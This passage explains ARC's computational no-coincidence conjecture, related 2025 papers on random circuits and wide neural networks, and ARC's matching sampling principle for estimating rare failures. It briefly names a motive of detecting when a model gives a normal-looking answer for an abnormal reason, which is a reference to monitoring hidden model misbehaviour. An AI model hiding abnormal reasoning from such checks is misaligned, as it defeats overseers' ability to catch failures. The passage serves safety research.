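ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is also very unlike a random one. It fits its training data far better than chance would allow, and ARC would like to explain why, in a form that a computer can use even if no person can understand it. Such an explanation might help to estimate the probability of very rare failures and to detect when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Neyman says a refutation of the conjecture might lead ARC to change its research direction.

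A proof of the conjecture would show that the advice strings exist but not how to find them, and it would apply to reversible circuits instead of trained networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the conjecture closer to trained networks by proposing random neural networks in place of random circuits. They prove that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each artificial neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU, the popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output.

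The conjecture appears to be still open as of December 2026. UK AISI lists proving it as a research problem, but Neyman suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. He thinks it is more realistic to find a particular V that probably works. There is little evidence for the conjecture so far. According to Neyman, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

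ARC has since adopted a goal that it can test more directly. *Low probability estimation* describes this "matching sampling principle" as the claim that whatever you can estimate by running a network on random inputs, you can estimate at least as well by analysing its structure. The team is starting with simple networks that have random parameters. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that ten or fewer people work on this approach. Random testing would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a trillion runs, so the analysis has to do better than sampling to find one. In ARC's earlier experiments on rare outputs, methods that looked inside the network beat simple sampling, which gives some reason for hope.
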